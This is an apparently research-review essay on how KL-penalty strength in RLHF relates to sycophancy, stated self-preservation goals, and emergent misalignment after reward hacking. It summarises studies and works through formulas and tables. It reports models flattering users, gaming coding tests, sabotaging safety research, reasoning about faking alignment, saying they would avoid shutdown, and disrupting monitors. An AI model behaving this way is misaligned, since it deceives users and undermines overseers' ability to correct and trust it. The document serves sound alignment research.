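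With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens rose during training but often fell back to where it had started. When a policy has changed at only a few tokens, nearly all of the penalty falls on them. To fix this, Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied each token's penalty by the starting model's certainty, raised to some power. For example, a power of 10 would cut the penalty to a quarter at a critical token with a certainty of 0.87 and leave it almost unchanged at tokens near full certainty. The policy then kept making the right choices and learned eight-digit addition significantly better.

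Despite the title, the experiment compares two forms of the penalty and does not report results without one. It also uses a tiny model and a single task. A separate result suggests that a better prior does not always help. Models already trained on longer numbers began with higher accuracy but tended to stop improving during reinforcement learning, possibly because they made fewer early mistakes to learn from.

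### Which penalty a run removed

How much a penalty restrains learning also depends on how it is implemented. When the copies did not lag, Shah and colleagues found that raising β lowered scores on mathematics and science questions for both models. Subtracting the estimated divergence from the reward consistently did better than GRPO's version of the penalty, which in effect penalizes the divergence in the other direction, token by token. At β = 0.05, the relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, which the model had not trained on. Moving GRPO's estimate from the loss to the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β they tried.

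Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss has no effect on average, and stable runs that did this scored about the same as runs with no penalty. Anyone who compared β = 0 with β = 0.05 using that code would find little difference and might conclude that staying close to the starting model doesn't matter, even though neither run penalized distance from it.

### What a run at β = 0 can test

Setting β to zero tests whether the explicit penalty is necessary for a given reward, learning rate and length of training. When the reward comes from checking answers, DAPO and the recipes that followed suggest that it often isn't. Good behaviour in such a run does not show that the pretrained model is irrelevant, because the policy started as that model and learned only from replies it could already write.

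Good behaviour in a short run at β = 0 also doesn't show that the feedback was sound. A low learning rate and a few hundred steps amount to mild optimization, so the weak-optimization explanation predicts good behaviour too, and the run cannot favour either explanation. A bad result is more informative about the penalty, but only if the experimenter also tests the starting model. Ivison and colleagues found that their trained 9-billion-parameter model cheated on two benchmark tasks, in one case by reading a cipher's secret key that it was supposed to deduce. They do not report whether the model cheated on these tasks before training.

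## Sycophancy and stated goals as RLHF training proceeds

A policy may become more inclined to flatter people without this showing up in ability benchmarks or average gold reward. Since 2022, researchers have measured such tendencies directly at successive points in training. They seldom report KL divergence from the starting model, so the number of training steps, or n in best-of-n sampling, has to serve as a proxy for it. Training steps are a rough proxy. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same settings can end at quite different KL divergences.

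### Stated views over the first thousand steps

The earliest large study of this kind is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic. They had language models write 154 sets of test questions about a model's opinions, personality and goals. They used them to test models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, at points from zero to 1,000 steps of RLHF.

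"Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" tested for sycophancy by opening each question with a short biography of an invented user, which made the user's views on politics, philosophy or language research easy to guess. It then measured how often the model chose the answer this user would like. The largest models did so more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and language-research questions. The rate rose steeply with model size, but it was already high before RLHF and stayed roughly flat during training.

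A model with zero steps of RLHF is just the pretrained model, so this sycophancy came from human text, and RLHF preserved the flaw. Its origin in human text is not very surprising, because people online often talk to others who share their views. A good text predictor that reads a user's description of himself will therefore predict a reply that matches his views.

Larger models more often said they wanted to acquire resources and keep their current goals, and pretrained models said some of these things before any RLHF. Further RLHF made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down, and it strengthened the political views they stated on gun rights and immigration. Perez and colleagues presented these changes as some of the first cases in which more RLHF made a model worse.

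The curves are plotted against RLHF steps and model size, not KL divergence. If these runs used a KL penalty as weak as the one Bai and colleagues used at the same company that year, the penalty can't explain the flat sycophancy curve.

### Sycophancy under best-of-n and during reinforcement learning

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from multiple-choice questions about opinions to the kinds of request that people actually make. They used three main measures:

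- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive a model's comments on a text become when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is how far a user's tentative guess changes the model's accuracy on factual questions.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, when it can name the right poet if asked.

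All five of the assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic in these ways.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or agreed better with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

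No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimization can magnify an effect this small. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24 points under the usual logistic rule. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.24 higher than every correcting one, and the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 73% of the time.

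Sharma and colleagues then optimized against the reward model used to train Claude 2. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as n grew. The drift is at most 2.5 nats by the best-of-n formula. The same reward model selected consistently less sycophantic replies when they added an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful replies and the assistant agrees, so it could distinguish less sycophantic replies but gave that difference too little weight by default.

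Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. As a check, the researchers followed a 52-billion-parameter helpful-only assistant, which Perez and colleagues had also studied, as it trained with a different reward model. Feedback and answer sycophancy rose in that assistant, but mimicry showed no clear trend. The researchers plotted these results against training progress and did not report β or KL divergence.

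Mimicry fell under best-of-n and rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model. This experiment can't show that the training process caused the difference, because the two methods started from different models. The reinforcement learning run also used its own mix of prompts and probably drifted much further from its starting model.

Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out, but the one used in training did not remove it.

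A last experiment shows how much selection depends on the replies available. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and prompted the helpful-only model to agree with them convincingly. They drew 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the best according to either the Claude 2 reward model or an idealized judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies the reward model selected were still sycophantic. The idealized judge reduced this only to about 25%, apparently because the model had not written a single truthful reply for those misconceptions in 4,096 tries.

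### When optimization increases agreement

Why should the same kind of feedback raise one form of sycophancy and lower another? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition from the reweighting formula for the optimal policy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the reference model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share that agree. Write M₁ for the average of the multiplier exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies and M₀ for the average over the correcting ones, each weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The new share of agreeing replies is

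$$p'=\frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1+(1-p)\,M_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Since an exponential can be hard to picture, it helps to look at weak optimization, where β is large compared with the differences in reward. Then exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

$$p'-p\;\approx\;\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big)$$

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards of the agreeing and correcting replies. The sign depends only on which group scores higher on average, among replies that the reference model already gives. The penalty strength sets the size of the change.

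The factor p(1 − p) captures the starting model's contribution. If the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the factor is 0.16. If it agrees 1% of the time, the factor is 0.0099, and the same reward changes its rate of agreement only a sixteenth as much. A model that reliably gives the correct answer whatever the user believes therefore changes little under weak optimization. This is perhaps the clearest sense in which a good prior protects behaviour, but the protection is limited, because under strong optimization M₁ can exceed M₀ by any factor.

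Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction can reverse as optimization gets stronger. In their example, with numbers added here, the reference model agrees 20% of the time. In case A, every agreeing reply scores 1. Corrections score 0, except for one in a hundred that is superb and scores 5. Agreeing replies average 1 and corrections average 0.05. Case B swaps the rewards, so corrections score 1 and agreeing replies score 0, except for one in a hundred that is so charming it scores 5.

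| β | Agreement in case A | Agreement in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 17% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 22% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 88% |

In case A, the weak-optimization formula predicts 23.8% at β = 4, which is almost exactly right. At β = 1 it predicts 35%, but the actual figure is 22% and falling as β decreases, because the superb corrections now dominate the average of exp(r/β).

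Case B is the most worrying because extrapolating from a few early checkpoints would get both the direction and the size of the change in sycophancy wrong. As β falls from 4 to 1, sycophancy stays below the starting model's level and the drift never exceeds 0.4 nats. Halving β again, to 0.5, raises the drift to 5.1 nats and makes nearly nine in ten replies agree with the falsehood.

Best-of-n works the same way, except that it weights replies by a power of their rank instead of exp(r/β). Because it uses only the order of the scores, agreement in case A rises much further, to 86% at n = 16, before falling to almost nothing at n = 1,000.

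### Where the reward's preference comes from

Optimization amplifies an existing preference for agreement, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the raters. They compare pairs of replies in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each pair, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply to log odds. If the average log odds over all such pairs is positive, a reward model that fits the raters exactly will score agreeing replies higher on average.

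Even if raters usually prefer agreement, the learned reward can favour correction, because their strong rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh their general preference for agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. Overall they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

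The paper also conjectures that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, since that person may share the misconception. This is relevant to assistants that learn from their own users' reactions.

### Measuring the reward's tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on the factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive replies scored higher on average than the accurate ones. This share was no lower for the larger reward models.

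They then split the prompts by the sign of this difference and applied best-of-n to a separate model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The tilt measured on one model's replies predicted the direction of change in another's, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is more limited. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised version, but the comparison has only two points and no β or measured KL divergence. The result is also in slight tension with the finding that most prompts tilt toward correction. Average sycophancy could still rise if the tilts toward agreement were larger, or if the PPO model had trained on a reward model with different preferences.

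The scores may also be confounded, because the two instructions produce replies that differ in warmth and confidence as well as in agreement, and the reward models may have been scoring those other differences.

As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a fixed number of points from the reward for every reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest deduction that stops sycophancy from rising is β ln(M₁/M₀), which is 0.79 points in case A at β = 2. With that deduction, the policy agrees 20% of the time, the same rate as the reference model. The paper proves that, among policies that do not increase agreement, this one is the closest to the ordinary optimum, but it does not test the remedy. In practice, the deduction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could learn to fool the detector.

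### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally showed what a change in the reward can do when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Within days, users noticed that the model praised nearly everything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

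OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses a weighted mixture of reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

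A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal deducts one point from a flattering reply and user ratings add two. If training adds user ratings to the main signal with a weight of 0.4, flattery loses 0.2 points overall, and with a weight of 0.6 it gains 0.2. With the same pretrained model, which flatters 20% of the time, and the same KL penalty coefficient, β = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 3% of the time under the first weighting and 65% under the second.

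This favours the feedback explanation, since the behaviour seems to have followed the reward. But it is a poor experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own. It published neither β nor the KL divergence, so outsiders can't tell whether the sycophantic model had moved further from its starting point than the model it replaced.

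### Following a trait from stage to stage

Some developers now publish their model after each stage of training, which lets outsiders see where a trait appears. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 lines of models. It cites another paper that distinguishes deferring to a view stated in the prompt from giving up a correct answer when the user merely challenges it. That paper found the second behavior largely absent from the base models it could measure, but present after later training. This difference would help explain why Perez and colleagues saw so much sycophancy at zero RLHF steps, since their test measured deference to a stated view.

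*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO, then stayed stable through reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. This is roughly what the theory would predict, since rewarding correct answers should do little to favour agreement.

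The DPO data does not clearly explain the increase. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the data for sycophancy with a language-model judge and with detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found very little of it. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly.

For most of the pairs, the developers had taken the preferred reply from a strong model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a weak model with 0.6 billion, rather than using raters' preferences. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset, whereas training on the pairs that GPT had judged produced less than half the effect. The gap in sycophancy between the strong and weak models predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. The trained model seems to have learned to be more like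 the strong model in general, including in its readiness to agree, even though the examples contained nothing to agree with.

This complicates the account by Shapira and colleagues. Their condition concerns the rewards for replies to prompts where the user is wrong. If few training pairs include such prompts, those rewards come from generalization, and a developer can't determine them by reading the comparisons. The starting model also matters because it determines how training on neutral examples generalizes to other situations.

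Stage-by-stage results also can't show whether the rise was gradual. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports finer-grained measurements over 1,000 steps of GRPO. Of its 40 runs, 20 emphasized a particular value, such as mentorship, and 20 suppressed one. The two groups' sycophancy scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, moved apart during training. By the end, 19 of the 20 emphasized runs scored above a neutral run's 2.61, and all 20 suppressed runs scored below it. The individual effects were small, and the uncertainty ranges of 38 runs overlapped the neutral run's. Still, runs of equal length moved in opposite directions depending on the training signal, so the number of steps is a poor guide to whether a trait will grow or shrink.

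### Stated answers and conduct

Most of this evidence consists of answers to questions, which may be a poor guide to what a model would do. This limitation matters less for sycophancy in a chat assistant, because the assistant acts mainly through its replies, and telling a user that a bad argument is sound is itself the harmful behavior. It matters more for stated goals, because a model's statement that it would resist shutdown is not itself an act of resistance.

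Such answers can also change during RLHF for more mundane reasons. A base model answers as whatever speaker the text suggests, while a trained assistant answers as an AI, and many of the AIs in human writing want to survive. Training also makes models more willing to take a definite position. Either change could make worrying answers more common without giving the model new goals, though neither rules out a real change in goals.

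Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a model's reports can match its behaviour poorly. GPT-4 reported an average confidence of 98.9% in its first answers, yet changed 32% of them when the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 reported 90.6% confidence and changed 86%. The poems show the same mismatch, since the assistants could name the right poet but still went along with the wrong one.

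Because of the mismatch, a model can also score well on tests and still behave badly. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released it. A developer who relied on such tests while lowering β could make the same mistake. For stated goals such as self-preservation, it is more informative to give a model a task and the means to cheat or resist, and to record what it does as training proceeds.

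## Penalty strength and emergent misalignment after reward hacking

Several researchers have given models the means to misbehave and recorded their behavior during training. In some of these experiments, misconduct appeared abruptly, whereas the average quality that Gao and colleagues measured rose and fell smoothly. The policy may have drifted past some critical distance from its starting model, or it may have learned one bad habit and other misconduct came with it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because learning a habit also moves the policy away from its starting model.

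### Sudden shifts in small agents

The best-known early evidence for abrupt change comes from agents that were not language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and kept the intended reward for comparison. For each proxy, they trained networks of many sizes, with parameter counts that varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

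In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed traffic. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the one waiting, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destination. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their simulations, including some with sharp drops, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning.

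These results are weaker evidence about the KL penalty than the phrase "phase transition" might suggest. Each point on the curves is a separately trained network, so a sudden drop between two sizes doesn't show a sudden change within one training run. The agents also learned from scratch, without a pretrained model or a KL penalty. Larger networks could carry out a bad strategy that smaller ones did not.

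Pan and colleagues also picked a trusted policy with moderate performance and measured how far other policies' actions were from its actions in the same situations. They then checked how often a problematic policy was further from the trusted one than an acceptable policy was, where guessing would give 50%. By average distance, the figure was 89% on one traffic task, but 53% on another and 45% on the COVID task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. Still, on some tasks a policy's distance from a well-behaved one barely predicted whether it behaved well.

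### Misalignment after hacking at Anthropic

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in unrelated situations after a model is trained on a narrow bad habit. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The experiment used supervised training on examples of misconduct, so it did not test whether a model would generalize in the same way from misconduct it discovered itself and was rewarded for.

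Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started from a pretrained model and gave it some knowledge of reward hacking, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that a model could pass by cheating. At intervals they ran six misalignment tests not directly related to those tasks.

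Scores on these tests stayed low until the model learned to hack, then rose sharply. When the final model worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. It reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its replies to simple questions about its goals. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the scores, and preventing the hacking prevented the misalignment.

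Another control is more informative about drift. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared. A policy that hacks nearly every time has moved well away from its starting model on those tasks under either prompt. The runs differed in what the hacking implied about the model, and that seems to have mattered more than how far the policy moved.

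The timing alone would not have shown this. Suppose a policy goes from hacking in one coding attempt out of a thousand to hacking in 99% over 100 steps. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, the log odds of a rewarded behaviour rise at a constant rate, so the hacking rate reaches 10% at about step 41 and 90% at about step 79, then levels off. The KL divergence on the coding tasks rises over the same period, from about 0.4 nats to 5.9. The timing of a trait that appeared during those 38 steps would fit the rise in hacking and the rise in drift equally well.

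### A replication that varied the penalty

Anthropic has not published the details of its training recipe, so outsiders could not tell whether the result depended on them. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

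They trained with DAPO on competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The reward was four points for passing the tests and one for using the required reasoning format. In the main experiment, they described possible shortcuts in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. They trained each model at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. They also trained a baseline at β = 0.02 on the same tasks with the shortcuts disabled.

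All four models learned to hack at most penalty strengths, which isn't surprising because the penalty was weak compared with the reward for cheating. Under the standard penalized objective, a four-point reward would offset the penalty on 200 nats of drift at β = 0.02. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO-style code applies the penalty differently.

The misalignment scores come from four tests. One uses open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, and another asks about the model's attitudes to AI alignment. The other two are scenarios in which the model can disrupt a system that monitors it or blame a colleague. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in the runs that Golechha and colleagues list. In the rows marked "documents", the models had learned about the shortcuts from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning and had no hints in the prompt.

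| Model and setting | β | Overall score | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Blaming a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 0.02 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 0 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 0 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
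| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 0 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

(The overall score equals the sum of the four rates divided by six. Apparently the two tests that the experimenters dropped still count, as zeros.)

The penalty made no detectable difference for Olmo 7B. The two runs differ by 0.3 points, less than the 2.8 points between two seeds of the same model at the same β in the documents setting. Those two seeds gave 65% and 39% on the test about blaming a colleague.

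The results for Olmo 32B look different. Golechha and colleagues report more misalignment at β = 0 than at β = 0.02, and a further sweep with this model includes a matched pair of runs with the same style of hint. At β = 0, the overall score was 8.6%, with 27% on the monitor test and 24% on the colleague test. At β = 0.1, these scores were 4.4%, 10% and 16%. Taken alone, the pair suggests that a strong penalty roughly halves misalignment.

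The rest of the sweep does not fit this pattern. It also included β = 0.005 and 0.02, but with the same style of hint, neither gave a higher misalignment score than the run at 0.1, which had the third-highest score overall, behind two runs without a penalty. Misalignment was highest without a penalty, but among the penalized runs it did not fall steadily as β rose. Lower values of β also led the model to hack sooner and more reliably, so the penalty may have reduced misalignment simply by hindering the hacking.

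### Limits of the replication

Most of the models scored higher than the baseline on the monitor and colleague tests, though GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. Scores on the other two tests changed little. Misalignment appeared only in some cases, rather than across the board as Anthropic had seen, and Golechha and colleagues say they hand-picked their most extreme transcripts.

The baseline was trained with a penalty, so a hacking run at β = 0 differs from it in both the penalty and the hacking. The baseline also probably drifted less than the hacking runs, because with the shortcuts disabled and problems this hard, the policy would rarely have passed the tests and so had little to learn from. A hacking run could therefore score worse than the baseline because it had learned to cheat or because it had drifted further.

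In the documents setting, Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned during training even with the shortcuts disabled, which suggests drift. This made the increase from hacking less clearly significant for this model, although its first seed had one of the highest misalignment scores in the project.

Some misalignment also appeared before any hacking. The synthetic documents alone significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, contrary to Anthropic's result. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from the documents, so their runs in that setting can't show the effect of hacking. In a setting that accidentally combined documents and prompt hints, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack and its misalignment score fell.

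Golechha and colleagues tested the first seed of Olmo 7B in the documents setting at every checkpoint. For every other run, they tested only one checkpoint, chosen by hand from just after hacking peaked. Testing one checkpoint is a reasonable way to look for the effect, but it can't show whether misalignment arrived abruptly. They used at most two seeds per model, and in some long runs the model lost the ability to hack and later regained it. They also rewrote the grading so that a judge model flagged only clear ill intent. This cut false alarms from confused or garbled replies, but it means the rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

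They logged KL divergence during training but compared the misalignment of their runs by β, which is a poor guide to how far a model has drifted from the reference model when the checkpoints come from different points in training. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI found misalignment about three times as high in models whose written reasoning openly reflected the hacking, with or without the penalty, so distance from the reference model alone did not explain the differences in misalignment between runs.

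Golechha and colleagues suspect that their hacks generalized poorly because there were only three. A policy can memorize three tricks that work on every problem without acquiring a general tendency to cheat. The researchers expected more varied hacks to produce more misalignment. They also suggest that open models may associate cheating with bad character less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of being a particular assistant. Either difference could make these models less likely to generalize from one kind of misconduct to another.

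### Hacking without broad misalignment

Another team tested the idea about variety in mid-2026, using reinforcement learning alone. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a larger open model, on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating in many ways. They gave the models no advance knowledge of the shortcuts and used no KL penalty.

Both models learned to hack reliably. They also hacked far more often than the untrained models on some unfamiliar tasks, though the transfer was uneven. On the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, both scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training. The team then tried to provoke misalignment by adding a stern instruction that hacking was unsafe and unacceptable. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores did not change.

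Both models became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them with supervised learning on the kind of data that Betley and colleagues had used. So the null result isn't due to the models being immune to the effect.

This result fits neither simple account well. Nothing in the objective held the policies near their starting models, and near the end of its run GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of replies, which suggests that it had drifted a long way. The team discarded that part of the run. The policies also cheated habitually, but neither this nor the lack of a constraint was enough to produce emergent misalignment. The team's explanation is that the models learned specific techniques but no general disposition to go with them.

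They did not measure drift, and they concede that training may have been too short or poorly tuned, particularly for Kimi. Nearly all the tasks were software engineering, so the models may have learned reward hacking as a habit specific to that setting. The synthetic documents that both Anthropic and AISI used might also matter, by teaching a model that reward hacking is a trait of a certain kind of AI. One commenter claimed that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published successes make the effect look more common than it is.

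### Penalizing drift in supervised fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that a KL penalty can prevent emergent misalignment comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: bad legal, medical and security advice, and insecure code. They penalized KL divergence from the original model on the same training examples. They tried penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1 and chose 0.1. This β weights the penalty against a prediction loss, so it isn't comparable with a β that weights it against reward.

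They compared the penalty with an alternative that doesn't measure distance: mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. The table gives misalignment rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. "General" refers to unrelated open-ended questions and "narrow" to questions like those in the harmful training data.

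| Training data | General, no defence | General, KL penalty | General, mixed-in data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, KL penalty | Narrow, mixed-in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by a little over 90% on every dataset, which could support the drift account. But it also weakened the narrow habit by between 31% and 62%, which could support the habit account, since the penalized model had learned less of the habit to begin with.

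The results with mixed-in data help somewhat to decide between these explanations. Those models fully learned the narrow habit but showed almost no general misalignment, even though nothing penalized their distance from the original model. So the bad habit was not enough to cause general misalignment, and a model could avoid that misalignment without staying close to the original. The extra examples seem to have worked by showing the model that its ordinary behaviour should stay the same.

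Kaczér and colleagues also found that the penalty blocks harmless learning when the new behaviour is unfamiliar. When they taught models arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the penalized models stayed at their starting accuracy of 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language that post-training data rarely includes. In their GRPO runs on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell gradually as the penalty weight β increased, from 91% at β = 0 to 88% at 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1, which was below the untrained model's 66%.

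These were mostly single runs, and the models were trained to copy prewritten bad examples. In reward hacking, the policy has to discover the misconduct itself, and a penalty can delay that discovery as well as limit its effects.

### Drift or a particular habit

The experiments give little support for the idea that a policy's distance from the reference model determines how misaligned it becomes, though nobody has tested this directly by plotting misalignment against measured KL divergence. If it did, policies that had drifted equally far would be about equally misaligned, however they were trained. Changing the wording of Anthropic's training prompt removed most of the misalignment even though the model still hacked. Olmo 7B was as misaligned with a penalty as without one. The unpenalized GPT-OSS and Kimi policies hacked freely but did not become broadly misaligned.

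The habit account does better, but it needs the addition that learning to hack seems to bring broader misconduct only when the model generalizes from the hack to the kind of character that would do such a thing. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that suggests why this might often happen in supervised fine-tuning. General misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable. So the broadly misaligned model may be nearer to the starting model, at least as measured by the weights. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could hold a model to the narrow behaviour, but that the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

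This is hard to reconcile with the view that good behaviour is close to the starting model and bad behaviour is far from it. The prior also contains malicious characters, and a small shift can be enough to reach one. A penalty on total distance discourages every shift, including that one, which may be why it helped Qwen so much. But it does not target that shift specifically.

The direction of movement may be a better guide. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared the main directions in which training changed the weights during mathematical reasoning experiments. These directions shifted substantially more in runs where the policy learned to hack than in clean runs. Restricting each update to directions found in a clean reference run delayed the hacking and preserved more of the policy's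 ability at the task, but did not prevent hacking altogether. The method also requires a clean run, which a developer may not have if the flaw in the reward is still unknown.

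## Separating the pretrained prior from weak optimization

Lowering the KL coefficient β lets the policy move further from the reference model and also makes it optimize the proxy reward harder. If behaviour gets worse, the policy may have lost something it learned from human text, or it may have optimized hard enough to exploit errors in the reward. Good behaviour at high β is just as ambiguous, because the policy has stayed close to its prior and has also optimized the reward very little.

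For the exact optimum, drift and reward cannot vary separately at all. Write λ for 1/β. The policy's average reward is then the slope of ln Z as λ changes, and it rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the policy. The drift is λ times the average reward, minus ln Z, and it rises at λ times that same variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

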